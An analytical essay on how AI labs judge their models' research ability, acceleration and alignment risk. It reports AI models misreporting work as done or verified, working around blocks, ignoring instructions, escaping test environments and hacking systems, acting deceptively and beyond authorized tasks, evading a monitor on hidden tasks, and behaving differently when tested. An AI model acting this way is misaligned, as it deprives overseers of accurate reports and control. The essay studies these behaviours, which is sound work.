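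In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved the credit after Anthropic worked out the full timeline.

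These follow-ups are a good example of feedback correcting an impression within weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that focusing on positive claims introduced some selection bias, since this would tend to miss contributions that staff had underrated. Here, as in the Opus 4.6 survey, it rechecked the judgments that made the model look powerful and largely left the others unchecked. That habit would lower a company's estimates of its models' capabilities over time, even if everyone involved were honest and careful.

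### From productivity to progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic argued that this didn't meet the threshold, a doubling of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, and making people more productive doesn't supply any. It estimated that productivity would have to reach roughly 40 times its level without AI, about ten times what staff reported, before overall progress doubled.

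We can work out what this implies if we assume that progress grows as a fixed power of productivity. For a 40-fold rise in productivity to double progress, the power has to be about 0.19:

40^0.19 ≈ 2

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

A fourfold gain in productivity would then make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The conclusion would still hold if staff had exaggerated their gains, as METR later suspected, since a true twofold gain would make progress about 1.14 times as fast. But the conclusion depends heavily on the power to which the productivity gain is raised. If it were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would exactly double the rate of progress. Anthropic calls its figure a best estimate and didn't publish the calculation, so outsiders can't check the most important number in the argument.

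### What replaced the survey

Anthropic reported no staff survey when it released Claude Mythos 5 in June. The impression from daily use was still the main reason for its conclusion, but Anthropic now supported that impression with counts of the model's failures in a sample of 886 everyday uses.

| Type of failure | Cases in 886 uses |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
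| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented key details | 3 |

In one of the 41 cases, a user asked Claude to monitor a software release. Claude checked for one kind of error, reported that everything looked healthy, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. Counting such cases is clearly better than giving a few chosen examples, because readers can see that this sort of failure turned up in about 5% of uses. But Anthropic used Claude to find the failures, so the table leaves out any that Claude missed, and there is no matching count of how often human researchers do the same things.

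In September, Anthropic reported Mythos 5.1's results on a new internal test called CoBench. The model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. CoBench avoids a difficulty with auditing games because its problems are real and their causes are still known. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

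Anthropic's staff felt that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work than the earlier Claude Opus 5, but it also scored slightly worse. Anthropic suggested that the low score might be an artifact, since Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. That may well be right, but Anthropic favored its staff's impression over the score, and measurements can only correct people's impressions if people sometimes accept them when the two conflict.

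Interpreting test results also takes judgment, because someone has to decide which score would be alarming. In a biology trial for Opus 4.6, experts using the model wrote laboratory protocols that averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8. The change didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, but an average of three failures would have been a warning sign under the old threshold and not the new one.

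Mythos Preview stood well above the long-run trend in Anthropic's index of capabilities, and the company had to decide whether AI was beginning to speed up its own development. It interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains came from human research. Later models made it possible to test this judgment. If AI had been driving the gains, we would expect each new model to pull further from the old trend. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were about as far above it as Mythos Preview, which supports Anthropic's explanation.

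In June, Anthropic described AI's contribution as well short of a sustained doubling of progress, and in September it reported the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Lifland and colleagues later used METR's November report to calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is not far below a doubling. Anthropic may have been right at the time, but it had warned in September that its indicators lag and would have trouble picking up a very recent acceleration, which is when a response would matter most.

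Even outside testing relies partly on insiders. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on benchmark scores and a questionnaire from Anthropic, an interview with one of the company's researchers, and a few tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did best where success was easy to measure and was below expert level where the work needed judgment, which matched the researcher's impressions. That agreement is some evidence for the finding, though METR's view was not fully independent of the company's.

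### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also judges how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rated this risk very low in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to low in the risk report it published on August 14. Anthropic made the change after companies disclosed that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

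Anthropic became more worried after a near miss, whereas people often become more relaxed. It had not found a specific faulty step in its argument, but its reaction was reasonable because a surprise is some evidence that the argument is wrong in a way nobody has spotted.

Risk ratings such as "low" and "very low" have no numbers attached, so it is hard to say how much more worried staff are when they choose one over the other. Anthropic's documents also use the terms inconsistently. The summary of its June system card rates the alignment risk as low, while the detailed section rates it as very low. In July, Anthropic referred back to that assessment as very low. Staff can't calculate a Brier score for "very low", so they can't learn from these ratings whether they tend to overestimate risk.

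The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. The company's case for low risk from known biological weapons depends partly on those filters. The disclosure doesn't mean that anyone misused the models, but people can't reliably judge whether safeguards are sufficient without accurate information about where they are switched on.

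### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks that staff give them, which is an alternative to asking people how capable a model seems. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Someone asked for an overall impression might have missed that difference.

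These figures also help explain how AI can impress people every day without being able to replace them. If a week-long project needed ten such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would finish about one project in 2,400. A researcher who stepped in to fix each failure could still finish the week's work far ahead of schedule. The rates also have a weakness, which is that they depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They would rise if researchers got better at picking suitable tasks, and fall if researchers became more ambitious.

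In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Missing a standard is a better reason to stop than a feeling of unease, because people can dispute the standard. But without the standard and the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed clearly or marginally. Shelving the model also meant that nobody would see how it behaved after release, which would have been the best evidence of whether the decision was correct. The same problem arises whenever people see outcomes only for the cases they approve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that model's behavior can't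 show how its predecessor would have behaved.

Google DeepMind's measurements of its AI progress seem to conflict with its leader's impression. In October, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speedup. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true, because a company can depend on AI for its gains without speeding up if progress is getting harder. Anthropic, for example, says that AI has been a key factor in *maintaining* its rate of progress.

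### What worried staff can and can't see

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

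These employees have seen things that most critics and optimists haven't. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had a model more capable than Mythos 5 and didn't plan to release it. Anthropic also removes many of its most sensitive measures of AI-driven acceleration from its public reports. An outsider may feel calm about AI because they are familiar only with weaker models.

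Insiders also get good feedback on some of their concerns. When a model breaks out of a test environment, the people running the test can find out within hours or days and see whether the next fix works. If they say a model is hard to contain, they are reporting what they observed, and the company could publish the tests for others to examine.

Insiders can only forecast whether the model would do serious harm if released to ordinary users, and they will get no feedback on that forecast if the company withholds the model. The decision to stop training also depends on the downsides of stopping and on what other companies would do.

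A report that "many employees" are worried about a model leaves out how many aren't. At a company with 5,000 staff, a reporter could find 50 frightened people even if the other 99% disagreed. To judge whether the worried employees can tell dangerous models from safe ones, we would need to know how many of them had feared earlier models that turned out to be harmless, and how many had been calm about models that later caused incidents. On the other hand, their employers make money by releasing models, so it would be more convenient for these employees to believe the models are safe.

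The same questions apply to reassuring judgments. Anthropic's view that its models don't seem close to replacing its researchers comes from people who work with the models every day and can't fully explain their reasons. So does the fear that the strongest models can't be released safely. Anyone who treats one as expertise and the other as anxiety needs a reason other than what each one concludes. The one real difference is that the view about researchers concerns something staff see at work, while the fear concerns events none of them has seen.

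Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. An internal model can still reach valuable systems and help build its successor. A company that acts on its employees' fears by withholding a model therefore still has to judge whether the model is safe to use internally.

### The checklist, task by task

A person at an AI company may make several kinds of judgment about the same model in one day. The table applies the five conditions to four of them. The ratings, like those in the table of professions, are judgments based on how people do the work.

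| Judgment about a model | Regular cues | Practice | Fast feedback | Clear feedback | Representative outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting its coding errors | Good | Good | Good | Mostly good | Partial |
| Its research ability | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Its alignment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good only for planted flaws | Doubtful |
| The chance that it causes a catastrophe | Unknown | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

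Engineers get excellent practice at spotting coding errors that surface quickly. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude told a user that a reporting tool worked from end to end, but it failed immediately when the user ran it. Security flaws and rare bugs take longer to surface. The cues that reveal errors can also change with each new model. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it almost never invented citations, which earlier models had done, but it occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found. Someone who had learned to check only whether the paper existed would miss the new error. Anthropic also warns that teams under time pressure may accept code they don't fully understand, in which case they won't get feedback on their judgment.

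Staff get only partial feedback on their judgments of a model's research ability. They learn quickly whether an experiment ran, and within a few weeks they can often tell whether a supposed breakthrough was as large as it seemed. They don't learn how fast the work would have gone without AI, a comparison that the developers in METR's trial got wrong. They get even less practice at judging whether a model could replace a whole research team, because only a few new frontier models come out each year and none has yet replaced one.

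Alignment is harder to judge because the most worrying failures leave no trace. In one set of tests, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task without Anthropic's monitor noticing in up to 22% of attempts. Anthropic could measure this because it set the tasks itself. In ordinary use, it knows only about the misbehavior it catches, which it found in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That low rate is reassuring about common problems, but a model that was good at hiding misbehavior would produce the same result. Models that recognize tests add to the difficulty, because staff may be learning how a model behaves when it suspects that someone is watching.

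Nobody has practiced judging the chance of catastrophe, but an engineer who correctly predicts a model's coding mistakes every day may feel just as sure about whether the model will cause one. Staff can contribute relevant facts, such as how often a monitor misses a hidden task or how many attempts it took to contain a model, but they have to combine those facts in an argument, which others can then check.
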